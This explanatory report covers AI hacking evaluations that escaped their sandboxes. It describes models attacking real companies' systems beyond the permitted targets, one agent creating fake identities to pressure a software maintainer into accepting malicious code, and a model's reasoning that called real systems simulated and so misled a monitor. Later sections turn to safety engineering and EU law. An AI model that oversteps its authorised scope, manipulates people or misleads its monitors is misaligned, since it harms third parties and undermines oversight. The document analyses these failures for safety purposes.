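
In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the computer as unrelated to the exercise. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic replayed parts of the run.

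In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This brought the total to seven runs, and in each one the model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

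Irregular's tests of other developers' models went wrong in much the same way. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its models attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 changed a website's database in early July, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

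Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that it guessed a password at a company that shared the fictional target's name, and found credentials for the other systems in public online repositories. Google said the model stopped in all three cases. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google thought it did not need to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked as intended. This is a generous reading, because the model stopped only after it had got in, and Google learned about it from Irregular about two months later.

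There were fewer victims than these accounts might suggest. Irregular says that different models attacked the same real website, so some of the developers were probably describing the same victim.

### Explanations from Anthropic and Irregular

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' training. (A harness is the software that runs a test and connects the model to its tools.) It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, and admitted that checking the connections better beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, could have revealed the problem sooner. Neither company explained in its post what it had thought the other was doing. The open connection was a misconfiguration in the strict sense, because both companies believed the network was sealed.

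According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the engineers normally check that a fictional company doesn't share its name with a real one, but this time they missed a little-known website. They had given the models the target's internal addresses as well as its name, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the mock network. The firm usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations. In November, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the tests had run without their isolation controls configured and mentioned time pressure, EconoTimes reported.

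Irregular also argues that the logs were too noisy to monitor with existing tools, which flag the attacks that a hacking test calls for. The break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic first counted six such runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. One person spending just ten minutes on each of the 141,006 runs would need about 13 years of full-time work to review them all.

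This explains why nobody found the break-ins by reading logs, but not why nobody noticed the open connection. If a test is supposed to have no internet access, any traffic to a public address is a sign of trouble, however normal the attack looks. A tester could also have tried to load an ordinary web page from the mock network before the first run. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, relaying a CNBC report, argues that the testers should have monitored outside traffic and stopped at once. Irregular gives models controlled internet access in some tests to make them realistic, so it can't ban all such traffic, but it could ban it in the tests it means to seal.

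Martin (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that Irregular had declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. Irregular later said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, so it presumably already knew that Google was affected. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but its silence kept the public count too low for another six weeks.

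Irregular also attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Irregular's post focuses on the company name that matched a real website, but that coincidence can't explain the program Mythos 5 published. If Anthropic is right, the fault lay in how Irregular isolated its tests in general, and choosing names more carefully would not fix it.

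Four AI developers had hired the same firm, so its badly configured test environment exposed all of them. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that this was a problem with managing suppliers, and that it would have been about the models' abilities if each developer had separately lost control of its models. That is a good reason not to count the four cases as independent evidence.

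But the open connection doesn't explain what the models did once they reached the internet, and Anthropic has changed its view of that behaviour. Its researchers gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence the model had seen during its run. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems, while the model's output in the original run had clearly done so in about 1% of cases. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and says it relied too heavily on the model's own account of what it believed.

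The same experiments cast doubt on whether clearer instructions would have been enough. In July, Anthropic thought that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its instructions had clearly listed which systems it could attack. The researchers later inserted a reminder of the permitted targets into replays of the Mythos 5 run. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier, and the real run lasted for nearly 1,900 actions. An instruction at the very beginning might have worked better, since the replays started near points where the model was already doing harm. Even so, it would be risky to rely on an instruction instead of closing the connection.

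### AISI's tests with the internet on

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, deliberately left its models connected to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created several fake online identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

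| | Irregular's tests of Claude | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Instructions to the models | No internet access; no limits on where to look | Which networks to attack, but no rules for using the internet |
| Runs affected | 7 | 10 of 122 |
| First detection | A search of old transcripts, months after the first incident | A security alert within about three days |

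Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate isn't comparable with the far lower one in Anthropic's review, because that review covered many different tests and models.

In some runs, AISI wrote the task wrongly, which gave the agent reason to think it could not succeed without breaking the rules. This mistake can't fully explain the agents' misbehaviour, because they also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid tricks such as impersonating people, partly because of the models' safety training.

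Leaving internet access on was an error of judgement, not a misconfiguration. AISI says the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models and that it did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. A setting that was reasonable for one model can become dangerous when a more capable model is tested.

AISI also had some luck. Its security team noticed the problem through general monitoring of the whole organisation, because an agent used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of discovering what had happened, but an agent that had not used Tor might have continued for longer. At Irregular, the earliest known break-in happened in January, and nobody found any of the break-ins until July.

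### Mistakes by specialists

The testers and developers knew a great deal about hacking and AI, but complicated networks, short deadlines and poor communication between companies still led to mistakes. Irregular has about 35 employees, and an AI executive interviewed by CNBC described it as one of the few organisations with the skills to test models at this level, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*. The developers' own experts also failed to notice the open connection.

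The developers were still partly responsible for the work they outsourced. Meta had blamed Irregular for the misconfiguration, but the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent a letter questioning Meta's own containment and monitoring, and how it authorised weaker safeguards for tests.

These cases are not direct evidence about unskilled people. Ordinary deployers might well make more mistakes per test than these testers did, but few of them would ask a model to attack a network. For example, a shop that checks its assistant with a list of questions doesn't give it any way to break into anything.

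The danger arises again when a company tests an agent that can act, such as one that issues refunds. If staff connect it to the real customer database, thinking it is a copy, the test could pay out hundreds of real refunds without any hacking. This would be Irregular's mistake on a smaller scale.

### Tests that wrongly report a model as safe

A badly set-up test can also give a dangerous model a good result. People are less likely to notice this than a break-in, because it has no immediate victim.

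In some of Irregular's runs, Opus 4.7 and the internal research model looked elsewhere after they failed to reach their intended targets. Anthropic does not explain why they failed. If a fault in the mock network made the targets unreachable, a properly sealed test would have recorded only that the model did not capture the flag, making the model look less capable than it was. AISI's badly written tasks could have had the same effect, and AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

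*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that faults in the tasks or scoring of popular tests could misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. In one test of airline customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks because the correct outcome was sometimes to change nothing. Safety tests are especially vulnerable to this error because an agent can avoid doing harm by doing nothing.

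Suppose the hardware shop sends its assistant 200 harmful requests. A technical fault makes 150 of them time out, and the scoring program counts each empty reply as safe. The assistant answers the other 50 and gives dangerous advice in 10 of them. The shop would report that 95% of the replies were safe, but only 80% of the real answers were. Anyone who read 20 of the replies would probably notice the problem, because about 15 would be blank.

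Many tests use another AI model as the grader, and persuasive reasoning may mislead it. Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning. The software caught the other incidents but missed this attack because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. A log of the network traffic would have been harder to dispute.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. The best model would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may be better at this. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), a follow-up found signs of changed behaviour in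 3 of 20 evaluations, though none of the three concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to release the model.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Mythos 5 did harm while describing the real internet as a simulation, so a tester who sees a model misbehave in an obvious mock-up can't be sure it would do the same elsewhere. Anthropic faced this problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

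Even a test that works properly can cover the wrong situations. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but suspected that similar bad behaviour might remain undetected. Anthropic did not find the January break-in by an early version of that model until August.

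Ordinary products have the same problem. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's argument, in a paper of 13 November, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. Testing FoloToy's bear with separate questions would have made it look safer than an hour of play did.

Deployers can run their own evaluations with free tools. With Inspect, which AISI released in 2024, the user chooses the tasks, the prompts, the tools the model can use and the scoring method. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, has one model hold long conversations with the model under test and another grade them, so it can find failures that single questions miss. Both save a lot of programming, but the user still has to decide what to test and whether to trust the scores. To measure how well companies use these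 tools, and not just how many use them, an expert would have to test the same products and compare the results.

A poor test adds risk only if people act on its result. Suppose 20 of every 100 assistants are unsafe. A good test passes the 80 safe ones and 2 unsafe ones, while a poor test passes the 80 safe ones and 16 unsafe ones. About 2% of the assistants that pass the good test are unsafe, compared with about 17% for the poor test, which is only slightly below the original 20%. If a company would normally have an employee approve each change an assistant makes to customers' accounts, but drops that check for assistants that pass, the poor test could leave it worse off than no test. If the company would have let all the assistants make changes without approval anyway, even the poor test helps, because it stops four unsafe ones.

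## Is the remedy simpler equipment, better training or a different operator?

People who disagree about the remedy usually disagree about what causes accidents. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency pumps while the reactor was losing water. The remedy is a simpler plant if this one was too complicated for anyone to follow in the time available, but better training and a company that passes on warnings if the operators lacked knowledge that others in the industry had. A designer might blame a light that showed only the signal sent to a valve, and fit a sensor that shows the valve's position. An owner who can't keep a crew in practice could hire someone who can to run the plant.

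### Removing the complexity or the hazard

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the case for simpler systems after Three Mile Island. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain the two conditions he considered dangerous. A system has **interactive complexity** if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't quickly see or understand. It has **tight coupling** if a change in one part rapidly affects many others, leaving little time to recover. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since staff have time to correct a mistake in the timetable. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow thought accidents in such systems were inevitable, so he called them "normal" even if they were rare.

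Perrow doubted that organisation or training could solve the problem, because complexity and tight coupling place conflicting demands on a crew. The crew must be free to improvise when a complex system produces surprises that no manual covers, but tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so they must also carry out fixed steps at once.

More protection may not help either. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that extra warnings and safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, summarises Perrow's advice as limiting how bad a failure could be. Perrow would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

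In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, advised engineers to use less of a hazardous material, find a safer alternative or eliminate the dangerous equipment, rather than add protective equipment. CEP (2012), a chemical engineering magazine, traces his approach to a 1977 lecture called *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*.

In 1984, a leak of methyl isocyanate gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant made the chemical in one step and used it up in another, so it didn't need to store tonnes of it. It had a refrigeration unit and a flare to help control the danger, but the refrigeration was off and the flare was out of service. A plant that stored almost none of the chemical would not have depended on anyone to keep that equipment working.

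Kletz's approach also changes how much skill the remaining equipment requires. In the earlier invented break-even example, each unprotected demand caused a loss of 100 units. If a safer material cuts that loss to 20, the expected loss with no safety system is 2 units a year, less than the 3.28 that a trained crew achieved with the system and the original material. But the system's harmful activations still cause a loss of 1 unit a year, so the break-even skill rises from 28% to about 65%. An owner who has removed most of a hazard should therefore reconsider the old protection, because a poorly trained crew may now do more harm than good with it.

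Dulac and colleagues accept much of Perrow's argument about backups but think he was too pessimistic, because backups were the only engineering remedy he considered. Designers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart that they can usually correct a mistake before it matters.

Kletz's remedy has limits. Some hazards are part of what people want, such as the speed of a car. Reducing a hazard in one place can increase it elsewhere, as when a plant that stores less of a chemical needs more lorry deliveries. And simpler equipment isn't always easier to use. Stability control added sensors and software to anti-lock brakes but required less skill from the driver.

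The original Tessa was an inherently safer chatbot because its replies were scripted, but much less flexible than a general model. Companies can apply Kletz's idea without giving up that flexibility by limiting what the model can do. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent issue refunds. Its payment software could reject any refund over £20 and stop after 50 a day. The shop could then lose at most £1,000 a day in refunds, whatever its filters missed and however badly its staff had set them.

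### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations that seemed to have very few accidents. The psychologist Karl Weick helped develop their theory of **high-reliability organisations**. Roberts suggested that an organisation qualified if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not.

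These researchers thought that good organisation could overcome the conflict Perrow described. In Weick's account, an organisation that trains everyone in the same assumptions can let people act alone, because their actions will be roughly predictable. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Weick also recommended stories and simulations for organisations that can't safely learn by trial and error. These could prepare operators for the rare demands Bainbridge described.

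The main objection from Dulac and colleagues is that the Berkeley researchers studied fairly simple, loosely coupled systems. La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organisations knew "almost everything technical" about their work, which is hardly true of a system that Perrow would call complex. A carrier in peacetime can also delay flights when conditions are bad. And the sailor has an easy decision, because junior crew can only stop a landing and can't order a risky one. (Leveson had developed a rival theory, so this is not a neutral review.)

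The objection is strong for nuclear plants but weaker for much of the equipment that unskilled people operate. Engineers understand lifeboat hooks well, for example, and a crew that drills with them and feels free to report doubts should be safer.

A company that reviews AI alerts could copy the carrier's rule by letting its most junior reviewer suspend a suspicious access key without asking anyone, but requiring a manager to restore it. An analyst might lose an hour's work to a wrong suspension. The company can't easily give its reviewers as much practice as carrier crews get, since the crews handle landings constantly and a small firm may get one real alert a year.

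### Does training work?

The international rules on electronic charts (ECDIS) were a large test of compulsory training. Between 2012 and 2018, most large ships on international voyages had to install ECDIS. In 2010, governments agreed at a conference in Manila that officers must train in ECDIS to serve on ships that use it. The training requirement took effect in 2012, with a transition period until 2017. The International Maritime Organization's model course lasts about 40 hours, and shipowners must also familiarise officers with the equipment aboard.

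Training has had disappointing results. The Ovit's officers had taken two courses, and assessors were still finding wrong safety settings on ships in 2026. A certificate therefore seems to be weak evidence that an officer can choose a safety contour. The courses may still have helped, but the equipment and the training spread at about the same time, so any change in groundings would be hard to attribute to either.

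By contrast, people used a fire extinguisher much better after a short briefing. They had only a few steps to learn, used the same device right afterwards and could see whether the fire went out. An officer on an ECDIS course has to learn many functions, may not use them until months later, and gets no sign of a wrong setting until the ship is in danger. Choosing an AI filter's threshold is much more like setting up ECDIS than using an extinguisher.

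Airline pilots get far more practice, normally with simulator sessions every six months, but they can still misunderstand their aircraft's automation. Mining Weekly's *Complacency, complexity pose problems in pilot training* quotes Michael Bowyer, a training specialist at the South African airline Comair, as saying that inadequate knowledge of automated systems was a factor in more than 40% of accidents between 2001 and 2009. The article doesn't name the study behind this figure. Those accidents may also have had other causes, so better knowledge would not necessarily have prevented them all.

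Individual crashes show more clearly what the training should cover. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* explains that pilots who always use the automatic throttle can lose the habit of checking their speed. At Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013, crews failed to notice that the engines were idling as they came in to land. SKYbrary recommends teaching pilots when to switch to less automation, and letting them fly by hand on ordinary flights so that they can practise between simulator sessions.

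An AI deployer could practise in a similar way by planting a harmless fake alert every month and checking whether anyone investigates it. This would give the office manager in a small firm 12 chances a year to do the task properly, instead of about one. The fake alerts would have to look realistic, or staff would only learn to tell them from real ones.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Ordinary practice could not have taught the first 737 MAX pilots about MCAS, a system that Boeing had left out of their manuals. MCAS lowered the nose automatically in certain conditions to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. Boeing wanted pilots of those earlier models to be able to fly the MAX without extra simulator training, and the US regulator agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals.

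MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots countered it for several minutes but did not cut power to the motor moving the aircraft's tail. All 189 people aboard died.

The aircraft had shown the same fault the day before. That crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the motor and completed the flight. Skill and the help of an extra pilot could therefore prevent a crash, even when the crew had never heard of MCAS. But Boeing had relied on ordinary crews to recognise the problem within seconds, and the false sensor readings also set off other warnings.

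After the crash, Boeing told airlines about the system and referred pilots to the existing procedure for cutting the power. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same problem and cut the power. They then had to move the tail by turning a wheel by hand, but could not because the aircraft was flying too fast. Power was later restored to the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

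Information alone had not been enough, so Boeing changed the software so that it compared two sensors, acted only once each time it detected a problem, and left pilots enough control to overcome it. Regulators also required simulator training before pilots could fly the aircraft again. The software changes did more to reduce the skill pilots needed than the training did, because a single faulty sensor should no longer cause this kind of emergency.

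### Designing for the people who will use it

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during its descent in 1999, they produced brief false signals, as legs of that type could. The software followed its specification and took the signals to mean that the spacecraft had landed. It shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. Making the legs or the software more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

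Leveson advises treating safety as "a control problem", according to the engineering magazine Control. The person or machine in control needs accurate information about the system and a way to act on it. The Three Mile Island operators had no indicator of the valve's true position and no procedure that suited the leak. Leveson would therefore ask why a reasonable person made the mistake, and then change that person's equipment, instructions or organisation.

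Human-factors researchers, who study how people use equipment, often try to make mistakes impossible. In operating theatres, for example, small cylinders of each type of gas have a different pattern of holes, which match pins on the anaesthetic machine. A nitrous oxide cylinder won't fit where the oxygen should go, so preventing a mix-up doesn't depend on a tired nurse reading the label correctly.

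However, designers can make things worse. *Safety behaviours* (2019), from the Australian aviation regulator CASA, describes a "complexity paradox" in cockpits. Pilots kept making errors despite additional warnings, so designers added automation to prevent them, and the pilots then had to watch the automation for faults. According to Bowyer, an older version of the Hercules military transport aircraft had 60 audible warnings, and a newer one has 780. A designer's mistake can also be in every copy of the product, as with MCAS, while a badly trained pilot endangers only their own flights.

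### Defaults, warning lights and compulsory checks

A **safe default** is a setting that protects someone who never changes it. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave a good argument for such settings in 1975. If a computer admits only people the owner has approved, a mistake usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of banned people lets in an intruder, whom the owner may not notice.

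But complaints about a setting don't always lead people to fix it properly. Ships' crews silenced their chart alarms instead. A better chart system could ask for the ship's depth below the waterline at the start of each voyage and calculate a suitable safety contour. Deployers may turn off an AI filter, as crews did with the alarms, if its default setting blocks too many harmless messages.

Among AI suppliers, Microsoft turns its filters on by default, while Google leaves its adjustable ones off by default for newer models. Neither choice is obviously right for every deployer, but Microsoft's better protects deployers who don't know the settings exist.

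A second aid is to make it obvious when a protection is off. Many cars have a switch for the front passenger airbag and a lamp that stays lit while the airbag is off. The silent alarm on the Ovit had no such indicator. In AI products, Databricks uses a small, easily overlooked icon to mark a filter that logs results without blocking anything. Microsoft requires customers to get approval before turning its filters off, so at least someone has to request the change deliberately. But the people who approved a change may have left by the time it becomes dangerous, so the current owner could also get a monthly reminder, which would take little effort to send.

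Designers can also keep a system from running when someone sets it up wrongly. Anthropic does this when a company tries to use Fable 5 without the required data retention. This is the most reliable protection against an unnoticed mistake, but it can stop useful work. It therefore suits settings that have a clearly right answer, unlike the choice of whether a filter should block at "medium" or "high".

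Finally, a supplier or company can require a check after set-up. The best-known example followed the 1935 crash of the Model 299, a Boeing bomber prototype. Two very experienced test pilots died because the crew had forgotten to release a protective lock, which stopped the wind from moving the control surfaces while the aircraft was parked. According to CASA, Boeing responded with written checklists for take-off, flight, before landing and after landing. The checklists worked because the pilots had the skill and had only forgotten a step.

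Making a check compulsory may achieve less. In 2009, researchers reported that the death rate after surgery in eight hospitals around the world had fallen from 1.5% to 0.8% with a short safety checklist. Hospitals in Ontario then adopted such checklists and had to report publicly how often they used them. They reported almost perfect compliance, but the death rate at 101 hospitals fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance. Some staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks, though Ontario's lower initial death rate also left less room for improvement.

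AI suppliers have made only limited use of such checks. Anthropic verifies that a customer's encryption key works, but a key with excessive access can pass. For a stronger test of a filter, the supplier could require the deployer to send ten messages the filter should block and ten it should allow before the product goes live. The deployer would have to choose the messages, since the supplier doesn't know the business, and choosing them would force somebody to decide what the filter is for. Google's, Microsoft's and Databricks' instructions do not appear to require such a test.

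### Giving the job to someone else

A company can also hand the job to people who do it every day. Shipping has partly done this with lifeboats. Since 2020, international rules have required the manufacturer or an authorised service company to carry out repairs and annual examinations, though crews still do routine inspections and have to launch the boat in an emergency.

For AI monitoring, the other operator could be the developer or a specialist firm. Each has different weaknesses.

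| Who reviews the alerts | Practice with real attacks | Knowledge of the business | Who can read private conversations | Who is affected by a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Little, unless it is large | Best | Its own staff | One company |
| The developer | Most | Little | The developer's reviewers | Potentially all its customers |
| A specialist | A lot, with enough clients | Some | The specialist's reviewers | Potentially all its clients |

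A specialist firm could get much more practice with real flags. In the earlier example, a small firm received about ten flags a month, and only one every 11 months was real. A specialist with 200 such clients would get about 2,000 flags a month, including 18 real ones. Checking all 2,000 at ten minutes each would take about 333 hours a month, or two full-time jobs. A team of five could keep someone on duty around the clock, and each client would pay a fortieth of one person's salary.

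Dependence on one specialist is a serious risk, as Irregular's four clients discovered, but it doesn't necessarily outweigh this gain. Suppose the 200 firms would recognise half of their real flags and the specialist would recognise 90% (both rates are invented). Of about 218 real flags a year, the firms would miss 109 and the specialist about 22. Even if a misconfiguration disabled the specialist's service for one month a year, it would miss only about 38. These totals don't account for the danger of all 200 firms losing protection in the same month, which an attacker who knew about the fault could choose for an attack.

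Greater skill is harder to weigh against a loss of privacy. A law firm may be unable to let an outsider read its clients' conversations, and a thief who broke into the specialist's systems could read flagged conversations from 200 companies. The outsider also has different incentives. A developer loses revenue when it suspends a genuine customer, but ignoring a major attack would hurt it much more publicly, so it might be too lenient or too strict.

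The parties can split the job between operators. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for example, assigns detection to Anthropic's software and investigation to the customer's staff. This preserves privacy but leaves the difficult judgement to people who may lack the skill for it.

The way banks handle card fraud suggests a better way to divide the work on some alerts. When the bank's software detects an unusual payment, the bank sends the customer a message asking, "Was this you?" The customer can answer without knowing anything about fraud. An AI monitoring service could similarly ask an analyst whether they had made 40 requests at three in the morning. The reviewer would only have to see the time and the account, and the analyst would know whether the requests were theirs. This would catch someone using a stolen key but not a dishonest analyst, who could answer yes.

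### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act uses training, design and the division of tasks, but the duties most relevant to competence are either weak or not yet in force. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required companies to address "AI literacy", which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI systems in an informed way and be aware of the risks. At first, providers and deployers had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of it among their staff.

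The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this duty from 27 July 2026. Companies now only have to "take measures to support the development" of literacy, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The preamble gives the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change, and says a strict duty did not suit every company. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), from a training platform, points out that taking some measures remains mandatory. But a company could probably comply by running a sensible course, even if the person who sets its filters learned little from it.

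The Act asks for more when a system is "high-risk", such as one used to select job applicants. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, shows how the Act divides the work:

- Under Article 13, the provider must give the deployer instructions, including what it needs to interpret the system's output and oversee it.
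- Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much.
- Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them support.

This division is sensible because requirements on the design come before requirements on the person in charge. But the articles contain no method for measuring competence, and a reviewer who is aware of automation bias can still approve an alert without reading it after seeing dozens that day.

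When a system is used to identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, which is an especially sensitive use, two competent people must separately confirm each match before the deployer acts on it. This should catch some mistakes, although each person may check less carefully because the other is also checking, as with Sagan's guards.

The Omnibus postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts. Many business uses of chatbots and coding assistants are not high-risk, so these duties won't cover them.

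Another change deals with warnings that don't reach the people who need them, as happened before Three Mile Island. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then tell that company about the system's known limitations and ways it can fail. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious provider may well do so.

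In one area, the law makes providers rather than deployers responsible for safeguards. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks this rule if its system could foreseeably produce such images and lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble's examples include refusal training, filters and abuse detection. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose, so a deployer who doesn't understand filters is not liable for an accidental image. But a small company that sells an image tool under its own name may legally count as the provider, and would then have to get the safeguards right without a large developer's expertise.

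There is no good evidence yet that these duties make anyone more competent. The high-risk rules haven't taken effect, and there appears to be no published study of whether Article 4 has improved how staff handle AI safety tools. A useful study would have staff set up a filter and investigate a realistic alert before training, and again six months later. The ECDIS rules give little reason to expect much from Article 4 alone. They named the equipment and required approved training, and many officers still couldn't set it up.
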